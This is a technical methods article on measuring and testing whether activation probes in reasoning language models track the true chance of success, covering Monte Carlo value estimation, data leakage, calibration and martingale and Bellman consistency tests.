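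At the last checkpoint of ordinary PPO, 49% of the 4,096 intervals had a nonzero measured change, and 33% had a ratio above 1. Most of the zero changes probably come from stretches where all continuations succeed or all fail, because two anchors with a true value of 0.5 would give identical counts only about 5% of the time.

A threshold of 1 is lenient. If the true value does not change, noise exceeds the threshold about 32% of the time, and the measured direction is then equally likely to be up or down. Such intervals pull the sign accuracy of even an excellent predictor towards 50%. With a threshold of 2, only about 5% of intervals with no true change would pass. A high ratio also does not imply a large change. If the count falls from 128 successes out of 128 to 126, the ratio is 1.4, although the value has dropped by less than 0.02. A tester looking for jumps therefore also needs a minimum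 size.

### What distorts the measured values

A tester who selects the largest measured jumps tends to select ones that noise has enlarged. If the true value stayed at 0.5 across 4,096 intervals, the largest change measured with 128 continuations per anchor would typically be about 0.23. To correct for this, the tester can sample fresh continuations at both ends of each selected interval and report only the new measurement. The exaggeration is smaller when the true value is near 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues' fall of 0.992 matches 127 successes out of 128 before the wrong claim and none after it, so noise can account for little of the fall.

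Neighbouring intervals share an anchor, so error in the estimate there creates a spurious negative correlation between their measured changes. If the estimate is 0.05 too high, the measured change before the anchor is 0.05 too high and the one after it is 0.05 too low. Measured changes therefore tend to reverse even when true ones do not. If the true value is constant, the correlation between neighbouring changes is −0.5, which a tester could mistake for overreaction. To avoid this, the tester can split the continuations at each anchor into two halves, using one for the interval before the anchor and the other for the one after it.

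Sampling noise also inflates squared changes. With 19 anchors, 256 continuations at each and values near 0.5, it adds about 0.036 to a sum of squared changes that should average 0.25. To correct for this, each change can be measured separately in the two halves of the continuations. The product of the two measurements equals the squared true change on average. A probe's predictions don't have this kind of sampling noise, so they don't need the correction.

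Length limits usually turn unfinished answers into failures. The measured value can therefore fall because the model has taken a long detour and is running out of room, even if its reasoning contains no error. The tester should report the share of unfinished continuations at each anchor. For training, *Trust the Critic More* (2026) replaces the final reward with the critic's prediction if an answer is still running after 10,000 new tokens. In a test, however, this would mix predictions into the reference used to judge them.

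Grading errors also distort the estimate. If a checker rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the measured value is b + (1 − a − b) · V on average. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.02, a jump of 0.3 shrinks to 0.28, which is harmless. Errors that depend on the prefix are more serious. If the model commits to an answer format that the checker cannot read, the measured value drops sharply even though the mathematics is sound. Sampling more continuations does not correct this error, so the tester has to read some of the graded answers around the largest jumps.

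### Narrowing a jump down to a single token

Measuring the value at every token usually takes too much compute. An answer of 4,000 tokens has about 4,000 prefixes, so sampling 128 continuations from each gives 512,000 continuations. If they average 2,000 tokens, a single answer requires generating about a billion tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion parameters on one A100, a widely used AI chip. At that speed, the job would take 57 hours, compared with about 16 minutes for 19 anchors. The estimates would still be too imprecise for most tokens, since by the formula above, measuring a change of 0.01 takes about 39,000 continuations at each prefix.

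It takes less compute to start with widely spaced anchors and search only where the value jumps. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes a binary search method of this kind, called Pivotal Token Search. The tester measures the value at the midpoint of an interval that contains a jump, keeps each half that still contains a large change, and repeats this until each change lies between two neighbouring tokens. For a single jump within 200 tokens, this takes at most eight new measurements, or 1,024 continuations at 128 each. Testing all 199 positions inside the interval would take more than 25,000.

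The search may not find a single token responsible for the change, because a fall of 0.3 can consist of many small falls. It can also miss jumps. Microsoft's report notes that the search is sure to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction. If the value rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.6 between two anchors, both anchors have the same value and the search never starts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their fixed anchors. Closer spacing makes such misses less common, and the tester can estimate how often they occur by adding a few anchors at random positions inside intervals that look flat. Each halving tends to keep the side where noise enlarged the change, so the tester should measure the final pair of prefixes again with fresh continuations.

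## Training a probe whose predictions can be tested

Once the tester has the answers and measured values, they can train a probe and compare its predictions with those values. A poor training choice can make the probe pass or fail the Bellman tests regardless of what the activations contain.

The tester should first divide the questions into training, calibration and test groups, and keep all answers to a question in the same group. Neighbouring prefixes of an answer are nearly identical and share an outcome. If the tester assigned prefixes to groups at random, the probe could do well on test prefixes by matching them to training prefixes from the same answer. Kirin found that a similar leak had inflated results in earlier versions of the looped-model study.

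### Predicting success or judging steps

A probe estimates a value only if it predicts eventual success. Some probes instead predict whether the current reasoning step is correct. These two predictions can differ, because a step may be correct but belong to an approach that the model will not finish, or be wrong but do little harm if the model usually corrects the error.

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to judge whether each step of a model's answer is correct. They sampled three answers to each of 10,800 maths problems, and a judge model labelled every step as correct or incorrect. The probe is a small transformer that reads the frozen model's activations at all tokens of a step. They scored it by PR-AUC, which measures how well a method picks out incorrect steps. On planning and general-knowledge tasks, which the training data did not cover, the best probe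 on Qwen3-8B averaged 0.667. The best process reward model, a separate language model trained to score steps, averaged 0.595, and random guessing averaged 0.368. This is a good result for finding errors, but the labels do not depend on what the model would write next, so we should not expect the probe's outputs to satisfy the Bellman relation.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* describes a probe that predicts eventual success. Qwen3-8B wrote one answer to each of 1,500 maths problems, and the probe, a logistic regression, used the final layer's activations at the last four tokens of each prefix. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. Two simple predictors, the uncertainty of the next token and the length so far, together reached at most 0.59. The design does not suit a Bellman test, which needs answers sampled with some randomness. The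 model always picked its most probable token, so each prefix has only one possible continuation, and its value is 0 or 1 and never changes within an answer.

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a tracker that also predicts eventual success. It updates a belief by Bayes' rule as each new stretch of text arrives, using token-level scores, words such as "wait" and "double-check", or clusters of activations. On the hardest level of the MATH-500 benchmark, the AUROC of one version rose from 0.500 after 5% of the answer to 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. Exact values would have an AUROC of 1 at the end, when the outcome is settled.

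*Internal Value Functions* uses hidden states to approximate the value function directly, and reports results as good as or better than those of process reward models with fewer resources. These results show how useful the estimates are in practice, but not whether changes in the estimates match changes in the measured value.

| Study | Predicts | Is it a value? | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Whether the current step is correct | No | Activations at all tokens of the step |
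| *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* | Whether the final answer will be correct | Yes | Final layer, last four tokens |
| Song, Li and Liu | Whether the final answer will be correct | Yes | Token scores, wording or activations |
| *Internal Value Functions* | Whether the final answer will be correct | Yes | Hidden states |

### Outcomes copied to every token

The training target that takes the least computation is the answer's outcome, copied to each of its prefixes. If the answer was right, the target is 1 at every prefix, even those from which the model usually fails. This works because each outcome is an unbiased sample of what the policy does after that prefix. The log loss used in logistic regression, like a critic's squared error, is smallest on average when the prediction equals the value.

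The number of tokens greatly overstates the amount of data, though. *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) measured this in a simplified football game with a computable true chance of winning. An estimator trained on 4,101 games, with 56 plays per game sharing one result, was only as accurate as one trained on half as many plays with independent results. Using every play was still much better than using one play per game. The estimates were worst early in the game. Even with this much data and only three input variables, intervals that covered the true chance 90% of the time had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average. A probe with thousands of inputs, trained on a few thousand answers, will probably do worse.

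Copied outcomes can also encourage flat predictions. Li and colleagues show that for an answer with outcome R and predictions v₁ to v_T, whose average is v̄,

(1/T) · Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalizes any change in the predictions. If a correct answer gets predictions of 0.5 and then 0.9, the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a constant prediction of 0.7. Over many answers, exact values still have the lowest loss, because their changes bring them closer to the outcomes on average. The penalty therefore matters mainly when data, training time or the predictor's capacity is limited.

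Li and colleagues trained a critic on only three well-separated positions per answer, and its squared error against measured values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the answer. A probe may benefit less, since its training cannot change the activations that it reads. Picking three random positions from each finished answer can also bias the probe toward the outcomes of shorter answers. If half of the continuations from a prefix succeed and end at 500 tokens, and the other half fail and end at 1,500, any given early position is three times as likely to be picked from a success as from a failure. The best-fitting prediction there is 0.75, although the value is 0.5. Taking every 200th token and weighting all positions equally avoids this bias.

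### Monte Carlo values and TD targets

The tester can instead train on Monte Carlo values. With 16 continuations per prefix, the target has a sixteenth of the variance of a single outcome, and neighbouring prefixes no longer take their targets from the same outcome. However, 5,000 training prefixes would need 80,000 continuations. A smaller set can still help diagnose why an outcome-trained probe fails. If a probe trained on Monte Carlo values tracks measured values on new questions and the outcome-trained probe does not, the activations contain the information and the outcome-trained probe failed to extract it.

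TD training uses no extra continuations. The target at each prefix is the probe's prediction at the next one, except at the last prefix, where the target is the actual outcome. This reduces noise but adds bias from the probe's current errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this trade-off, which also applies to λ in generalized advantage estimation. Xu and colleagues chose TD training for their value probe because a probe trained on outcomes can rely on fixed features of the question. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) used TD training on hidden states to estimate question difficulty.

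TD training fits a probe to the same relation that the Bellman tests check, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than it would be for an outcome-trained probe. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), TD targets gave a robot's success predictor substantially better temporal consistency than copied outcomes did, but about the same ability to tell successes from failures. So consistency can improve without the predictions becoming more informative about the outcome. Failure on new questions is stronger evidence, because a TD-trained probe was trained to satisfy the relation being tested.

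An implementation detail can also make TD training converge on the wrong values. Normally, it treats the next prediction as a fixed target and adjusts only the current one. If it adjusts both to minimize the squared TD error, it favours small changes between predictions. In the example with steps A and B, the probe would then learn 0.6 and 0.35, the same predictions as the forecaster who always moves halfway, instead of 0.7 and 0.2.

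Training on copied outcomes is therefore the best default for a consistency test. To check whether TD training helps, a tester can train a second probe with TD and compare both probes' predictions with measured values.

### Which activations to read and with what kind of probe

The choice of layer may not matter much. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, trained separate success classifiers on five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, from the last to the sixteenth from the end, and found no significant difference between them. Tokens near the end of the answer gave better predictions than earlier ones. A tester can compare a few layers by cross-validation on the training questions and choose one before looking at the test questions.

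The choice of tokens the probe reads matters more for the Bellman relation, because a probe that loses earlier information can violate the relation even when it is calibrated. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) probably contains an example. A probe reading the last four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but only 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 from 32 onwards. Bulut attributes this drop to the activations reflecting the question's difficulty at first and then gradually losing that information. The predictions would then drift towards the average success rate even if the true value stayed the same.

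To prevent this, the tester can give the probe the activations at the end of the prompt, recent activations, and an average over all tokens so far. A small network that reads the whole sequence of activations up to the current token would retain more information, but it can overfit more easily.

Logistic regression is a sensible starting point because it needs little data, and if it works, a simple weighted sum of the activations is enough to read the information. Nonlinear probes can be more accurate. Piotrowski and colleagues found that gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision rules, predicted success better than logistic regression. But the trees' output changes in steps as an input crosses a threshold, which could add artificial jumps to the predictions. A two-layer network avoids that problem. If it beats logistic regression on new questions, the activations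 contain some information that a weighted sum misses.

### Keeping later tokens out

In a standard language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, but preprocessing can add information from later tokens. If the tester normalizes each answer by subtracting its average activation over all tokens, the normalized activation at token 50 contains information about how the answer ended, because the average includes the final lines. The probe may then predict 0.9 or 0.1 at a prefix whose measured value is 0.5, which would look like foresight. The tester should compute means and standard deviations from the training questions, or only from tokens up to the current one.

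Smoothing predictions with an average centred on the current token causes the same problem. So does giving the probe the fraction of the answer completed so far, because that reveals the final length. Piotrowski and colleagues average the predictions over an answer's last 16 tokens, which is fine for judging finished answers, but nobody can identify those tokens while the model is still writing. Song, Li and Liu exclude all of these methods by requiring that each input come from the prefix alone and that everything fitted to data be fixed before the test.

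A leak can also come from where the text is cut. In Kirin's first test on grade-school maths problems, the text ended at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so the end point depended on the same number used to grade the answer. On the logic task, 56% of the answers with a readable result stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line. Such prefixes can be included in a value test, since their value is close to 1, but the tester should report them separately because a probe can do well on them by recognizing an answer that has already been stated.

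### Separating progress from question difficulty

A probe can score well by recognizing hard questions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, half of the problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success from the easy or hard label alone would give an AUROC of 0.77.

Bulut gives a formula that shows how difficulty enters the score:

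AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The other two terms are the AUROC on those pairs and on pairs from different questions. A predictor that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. With one answer per question, λ is 0, and the pooled score provides no information about progress within an attempt. Even with many answers to each of 1,000 similar questions, λ is only about 0.001, so the tester has to compute the within-question score separately.

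To see how much difficulty alone can explain, Bulut predicted the success of each of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. This used neither the question nor the answer itself, yet the AUROC was 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt the early probe from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* on a smaller DeepSeek model, using a public set of 256 answers to each of 128 problems. The rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, close to the original 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions up to token 512.

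The activations contain some information about the particular attempt. When Bulut removed each problem's average activation before training the probe, the within-problem AUROC was 0.556 at token 32. Three problems with few failures accounted for most of the signal, and in two of them the failed answers were much shorter than the correct ones.

Kirin's within-question result, mentioned earlier, is somewhat more favourable to probes. The table sets it beside the scores across questions, all for the same set of logic questions and the first 48 tokens of reasoning:

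| Predictor | AUROC across questions | Correct answer ranked higher within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, adding activations to the other features raised performance by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). In a check on all 237 available pairs, rather than the 73 used for the table, the probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the result appeared earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one, but only 52% of the other pairs. The probe may therefore mostly detect when a model is quickly reaching a wrong answer.

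### Baselines

The tester should train simpler predictors on the same questions and outcomes: one on token confidence, one on the position and length so far, one on the text of the prefix, and one on the question alone. Length can be a surprisingly strong predictor. On Kirin's grade-school maths answers, length features had an AUROC of 0.687 at the final-answer line, compared with 0.745 for activations.

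The hardest baseline to beat is a classifier that uses only the text. A simple word-frequency classifier, given the same 48 tokens as Kirin's probe, ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, so the visible text was as informative as the activations. A probe that only matches such a baseline could still behave like a value function, but its accuracy would not show that the activations contain anything beyond the text.

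For the question-only baseline, the tester can use the model's success rate on a separate batch of answers to the same question. Reusing the test answers distorts the comparison, even if each answer is left out of its own baseline. If four of eight answers are correct, the baseline would be 3/7 for each correct answer and 4/7 for each wrong one, so it would rank every wrong answer above every correct one.

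Kirin first built its combined predictor by compressing 24,576 activation values together with a handful of simple features. The simple features kept almost no weight (0.011% in one case), so the predictor performed no better than one using activations alone. Compressing only the activations and adding the simple features afterwards solved this.

### Checking calibration by position

Testing the Bellman relation requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Common training settings can distort the probabilities without changing the ranking. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* and Ni and colleagues both give more weight to the rarer class during training. If 80% of answers succeed and the weights balance the two classes, the probe predicts 0.5 for a prefix whose value is 0.8, and 0.2 for one whose value is 0.5. The tester should train without such weights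 or correct for their effect.

Calibration also has to hold at each position. Suppose that among prefixes with a prediction of 0.6, early ones succeed 50% of the time and late ones 70%. If there are equally many of each, the probe looks calibrated overall, but its predictions are too high early and too low late. They would therefore tend to fall over the course of an answer even where the true value does not change.

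To check for this, the tester takes predictions on the calibration questions at fixed token counts, such as every 500 tokens, and sorts the predictions at each count into about ten groups by size. In each group, the average prediction should match the share of answers that succeed. When that share is near 0.5, its standard error is 0.025 for a group of 400 independent answers. The average prediction over all answers should also equal the overall success rate at every position, provided that finished answers are still counted, with their outcomes in place of predictions.

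If the predictions are off, the tester can correct their log-odds:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the original prediction and p′ the corrected one. The tester fits a and b to outcomes on the calibration questions and lets them vary smoothly with the token count, because fitting them separately for each block of 500 tokens would create a jump at every boundary. The tester then applies the correction unchanged to the test questions and reports the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) at each position.

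The calibration questions should resemble the test questions. *TRACE* (2026), which estimates correctness from features of the generation process, found that its estimates still ranked answers well on a new task but could be poor as probabilities. On one dataset the Brier score was 0.347, worse than the 0.25 obtained by always predicting 0.5.

Song, Li and Liu also compared their tracker with sampled continuations, using 120 prefixes and four continuations from each in three settings. The tracker had a better Brier score than the raw scores it started from, but its correlation with the measured success rate was only 0.15, 0.07 and −0.11. Four continuations give a noisy measurement, which weakens any correlation. Still, in the setting with the negative correlation, the tracker's Brier score of 0.247 was worse than the 0.222 or less that would have come from always predicting the average success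 rate of 33%.

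## Computing the consistency tests

Once the probe has made a prediction at every anchor, the tester can check the predictions for consistency. The five tests are ordered from least to most computation. Average increments, regressions and squared movement need only the predictions and outcomes. The Bellman residual also requires running the language model for a few extra tokens, and the last test compares the predictions with Monte Carlo values.

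The two-step example can illustrate all the tests. The value starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 after step A, which has probability 0.6, or to 0.2 after step B. One faulty predictor, the constant predictor, outputs 0.5 until the outcome arrives. Another, the flattened probe, starts at 0.5 and outputs 0.54 after A and 0.44 after B, so it moves in the right direction but only a fifth as far as it should.

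### Average increment at each position

For each anchor t, the tester averages the increments over all n answers:

d̄ₜ = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − pᵢ,ₜ)

Here pᵢ,ₜ is the prediction for answer i at anchor t, or the outcome if the answer has already finished. If the predictions are true values, every average is zero apart from sampling error. The test assumes that the policy itself generated the answers and that the anchors are at fixed token counts.

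A nonzero average increment means the predictions drift at that position. The averages over all positions add up to the success rate minus the average first prediction, so even a constant error shows up in them as answers finish. If 20% of the answers finish between tokens 2,000 and 2,500, a probe that is always 0.1 too high has an average increment of −0.02 over that interval.

Aligning the answers by their endings and averaging their last increments would invalidate the test, as anchors at fixed fractions do, because nobody knows in advance when an answer will end.

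The constant predictor passes this test. The flattened probe also passes because its errors after A and B cancel out, giving an average of 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.5 after the first step.

### Regressions on what the prefix already shows

To find errors that cancel in an average, the tester can try to predict them. One regression uses the next increment and the other uses the outcome R:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = α + β · pₜ + θ · xₜ + error

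R − pₜ = α + β · pₜ + θ · xₜ + error

Here xₜ is any other feature available at anchor t, such as the previous increment, the number of tokens so far, or the model's success rate on a separate batch of answers to the same question. For true values, the martingale property implies that α, β and θ are all zero. The next increment is less noisy than the outcome, but the outcome also reveals errors that the probe corrects slowly or not at all.

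The flattened probe clearly fails. The outcome minus the prediction averages 0.70 − 0.54 = +0.16 after A and 0.20 − 0.44 = −0.24 after B. The error changes by 0.40 when the prediction changes by 0.10, so β = 4. A positive β means the predictions stay too close to their average, and a negative β means they are too extreme or noisy. For the constant predictor, β is undefined because the prediction never varies. Testing with a feature that distinguishes A from B shows that this predictor also fails, since its errors average +0.2 after A and −0.3 after B.

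A failed test means different things depending on which features predict the error. If the error can be predicted from the probe's own earlier predictions, the sequence is inconsistent, because the probe has lost or misused information it had. If only other features predict the error, such as the wording of a step, the predictions may be consistent but fail to use the information in those features.

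Standard errors should allow for unequal variances, because increments are large in some stretches and tiny in others. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin with 100 sequences of rational beliefs, an ordinary test for correlation between successive changes rejected rationality 67% of the time instead of 5%. A regression with these standard errors lowered the rate to 5%. If the test uses many features, some will seem to predict errors by chance, so the tester should fit the coefficients on half of the questions and check them on the other half.

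The Brier score can separate badly scaled predictions from uninformative ones. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which deals with success prediction for robots, extends the score to whole sequences of predictions and splits it into two components. At a single position, the split is

E[(R − p)²] = E[(η − p)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

where η is the actual success rate among prefixes that receive the prediction p. The first part measures calibration error, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even after perfect recalibration. After the first step of the example, exact values score 0 + 0.19, the flattened probe about 0.04 + 0.19, and the constant predictor 0 + 0.25. The flattened probe thus contains all the information that exact values do, and rescaling its output would repair it. No rescaling can help the constant predictor.

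The Martingale Score of He and colleagues is based on the same kind of regression. It is the slope β from regressing the change in belief on the current belief alone. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, rated the beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. All three exceptions involved paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to keep its initial view. The score averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on conference papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a belief that is 0.3 higher before a reasoning step predicts a change that is about 0.03 higher. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

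He and colleagues call the positive slope belief entrenchment. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. Random errors by the judge probably don't explain the positive slope, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to precede a fall, which pushes the slope down. But the score covers only part of the martingale property because it ignores the intercept α, so a belief that rose by 0.1 at every step would score zero.

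The Martingale Score tests expressed beliefs, not probes, and the same slope would also mean something different for a probe. If the regression ends with the actual outcome, a positive slope shows that the earlier predictions were underconfident. A positive slope between two stated beliefs may instead mean that the later one is overconfident.

### Total squared movement

The tester sums the squared increments in each answer, including the one from the last prediction to the outcome, and averages these sums across answers. The expected value of this average is the average of p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the probe's first prediction. Augenblick and Rabin, who devised this test, report the first average divided by the second, which should be 1. Dividing the averages is safer than averaging one ratio per answer, because those ratios can vary enormously.

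The flattened probe's movement is 0.002 at the first step and 0.228 at the last. The total of 0.231, against an expected 0.25, gives a ratio of 0.92. A real flattened probe could easily go unnoticed here, since most of its missing movement reappears when the outcome arrives. The constant predictor has a ratio of exactly 1. An identity from Augenblick and Rabin explains why. The movement at one step, minus the fall in uncertainty, is

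(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The right-hand side is positive when a prediction moves back towards 0.5 and negative when it moves further away. Excess movement therefore measures a tendency to return to 0.5. It is zero for any step that starts at exactly 0.5, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would pass even if the model answered every question correctly. This weakness matters because prompts of medium difficulty, which are the most useful for the other tests, start near 0.5.

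The movement test can be quite sensitive away from 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 belief sequences that reacted too weakly to evidence. The movement test detected the problem in 63% of the sets, compared with 14% for a test of correlation between successive changes and 8% for a test of the average change. When the only fault was a starting belief of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the test of the average change detected it in 52% of the sets and the movement test in 6%, which is about the rate of false alarms.

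Overreaction in one part of an answer can also cancel underreaction in another. Augenblick and Rabin found that the total movement of prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly matched the fall in uncertainty, although prices overreacted early in sporting events and underreacted later. The tester should also compare movement with the fall in uncertainty within each interval.

Movement well above its expected size is often a sign of noise. Irrelevant details such as a comma or a line break can push a probe's prediction up or down, even though the probe always gives the same prediction for the same prefix. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the expected excess at each step. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each answer has 20 predictions, the excess is 2 × 20 × 0.0025 = 0.10, which raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.4 for answers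 that start with a prediction of 0.5.

Reading the same probe at 200 positions would raise the ratio to about 5, because each reading adds noise while the expected movement of the true values stays the same. If the excess falls by about half when the tester uses only every second anchor, independent noise is the likely cause. Noise also makes neighbouring increments tend to go in opposite directions, as it does for Monte Carlo values. In the example with 20 predictions, the correlation between neighbouring increments would be about −0.14 instead of zero.

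A single answer can occasionally have enough movement to fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when consistent beliefs start at 0.5, their total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. There is no corresponding minimum, because exact values can approach certainty in many tiny steps.

### The Bellman residual at a single prefix

The tests so far use only the tokens that the model happened to write. But the model also assigns probabilities to the tokens it could have written, so the tester can check the Bellman relation directly:

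B(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s + a) − p(s)

The tester runs the model on the prefix s, appends each of the most likely next tokens separately, and reads the probe's prediction after each one. If a token ends the answer, the graded outcome replaces the prediction. B(s) is the weighted average of these values minus the prediction at s, and it should be zero.

The probabilities must include the effect of the sampling settings, which can make the calculation easier. In their mathematics training, Wang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The policy can write only those tokens, so an average weighted by their rescaled probabilities can be exact. Without such a cut-off, the tester can stop at tokens covering 99% of the probability. The omitted predictions lie between 0 and 1, so they can change the weighted average by at most 0.01.

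A residual at one prefix contains no sampling error from the choice of token, and positive errors on some questions cannot cancel negative ones on others. Small residuals still matter because an average of 0.0002 per token adds up to a drift of 0.4 over 2,000 tokens. The tester should therefore multiply the average residual by the length of the answer before calling it negligible.

Predictions can have zero residual and still be inaccurate. In the earlier factorization example, the value is 0.66 before the choice, 0.9 after the correct 3 (probability 0.7) and 0.1 after the wrong 7. A probe that outputs 0.66, 0.72 and 0.52 has zero residual, because 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.66. But its output falls by only 0.14 after the 7, while the true value falls by 0.56. The constant and flattened predictors also have zero residual at the first step of the two-step example.

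The Bellman relation also limits how far the value can change at a likely token:

|V(s + a) − V(s)| ≤ 1 − π(a | s)

This holds because V(s) is a weighted average in which the other tokens have a total weight of 1 − π(a | s), and their values lie between 0 and 1. A token with probability 0.99 therefore cannot change the value by more than 0.01. If the probe's prediction changes by 0.05 at that token, at least one of the predictions before and after it is wrong. This check needs no extra model runs if the tester saved the token probabilities, and it is a good way to find noise caused by punctuation and other predictable tokens.

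There are too many possible 50-token continuations to list, so the tester can instead sample several from the same prefix, read the probe at the end of each, and average the predictions without finishing the answers. *BRIAR* (2026) describes a training method that arranges sampled answers in a tree, where each branch adds one segment of reasoning. Such a tree would provide the data for this version of the test.

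The published measure most similar to the residual is drift, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured for a model's choices among fixed answers in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times within one text, so that each answer followed the model's own earlier ones. They defined the model's belief as the probabilities it gives to the options for its next answer. Drift is the distance between these probabilities and the average probabilities several answers later, computed without a regression, and it is zero for a martingale.

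On a commonsense question, Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by including up to five of the model's independent answers in the prompt, and by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. But lower drift did not always bring better calibration. With five independent answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the CommonsenseQA benchmark rose from 50% to 78%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for good probabilities. Their results concern output probabilities over repeated answers, whereas a probe predicts success from activations during a single line of reasoning.

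### Comparison with Monte Carlo changes

The most demanding test compares each predicted change with the change in the Monte Carlo value over the same interval. The tester fits a line:

measured change = a + b · predicted change + error

For exact values, a = 0 and b = 1. The measured change goes on the left because sampling noise there only adds scatter, whereas noise in the variable on the right would pull the slope towards zero. A slope above 1 means the predictions change too little, and a slope below 1 means they change too much or contain noise. The flattened probe has a slope of 5, since the true changes of +0.20 and −0.30 correspond to predicted changes of +0.04 and −0.06.

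Correlation measures how closely the changes match, ignoring their scale. The flattened probe has a correlation of 1 at the first step, so a high correlation does not show that jumps have the right size. A moderate correlation may partly reflect measurement noise. If true changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each measured value comes from 128 continuations near 0.5, even changes in the exact values would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the measured changes.

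Sign accuracy uses less of the data and ignores the size of changes, so the flattened probe scores 100%. A nearly constant predictor with tiny random movements scores about 50%, but the right baseline can be higher than that. In the example, always predicting a rise would be right 60% of the time, because A is more common than B. The tester should report this baseline next to the probe's score and apply the same filter for noisy intervals to both.

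Comparing changes cannot reveal a constant error, so the tester should also report the average difference between predictions and Monte Carlo values.

### Why no single test is enough

The table shows the test results for exact values and five faulty predictors. The final error is the average outcome minus the prediction after A or B, and the last column is the slope b at the first step. The average first increment equals the Bellman residual here because every answer starts from the same prefix.

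| Predictor | Start, A, B | Average first and last increment | Final error after A and B | Movement (expected) | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.50, 0.70, 0.20 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.250 (0.250) | 1 |
| Constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 and 0 | +0.20 and −0.30 | 0.250 (0.250) | undefined |
| Flattened | 0.50, 0.54, 0.44 | 0 and 0 | +0.16 and −0.24 | 0.231 (0.250) | 5 |
| Overreacting | 0.50, 0.80, 0.05 | 0 and 0 | −0.10 and +0.15 | 0.340 (0.250) | 0.67 |
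| Always 0.1 too high | 0.60, 0.80, 0.30 | 0 and −0.10 | −0.10 and −0.10 | 0.260 (0.240) | 1 |
| Square of the exact value | 0.25, 0.49, 0.04 | +0.06 and +0.19 | +0.21 and +0.16 | 0.279 (0.188) | 1.11 |

In every column except the final errors, at least one faulty predictor gets the same result as exact values. The final errors distinguish all five faulty predictors from exact values only because the example has two kinds of prefix and we know which is which. In real answers, the tester has to guess which features distinguish promising prefixes from hopeless ones, and a regression without the right feature would miss the constant predictor. Monte Carlo values avoid this guesswork, but they take more compute than the other tests, so the tester can estimate them at only a few prefixes and has to use them together with the other tests.

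### Uncertainty and many positions

A test set can contain thousands of increments but only a few dozen independent questions. If the predictions were exact, increments from separately sampled answers to the same question would be uncorrelated. A real probe's errors are usually correlated because its predictions for a given question tend to be wrong in the same way each time. With eight answers per question and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the standard error of an average is about 1.3 times the value calculated by treating the answers as independent.

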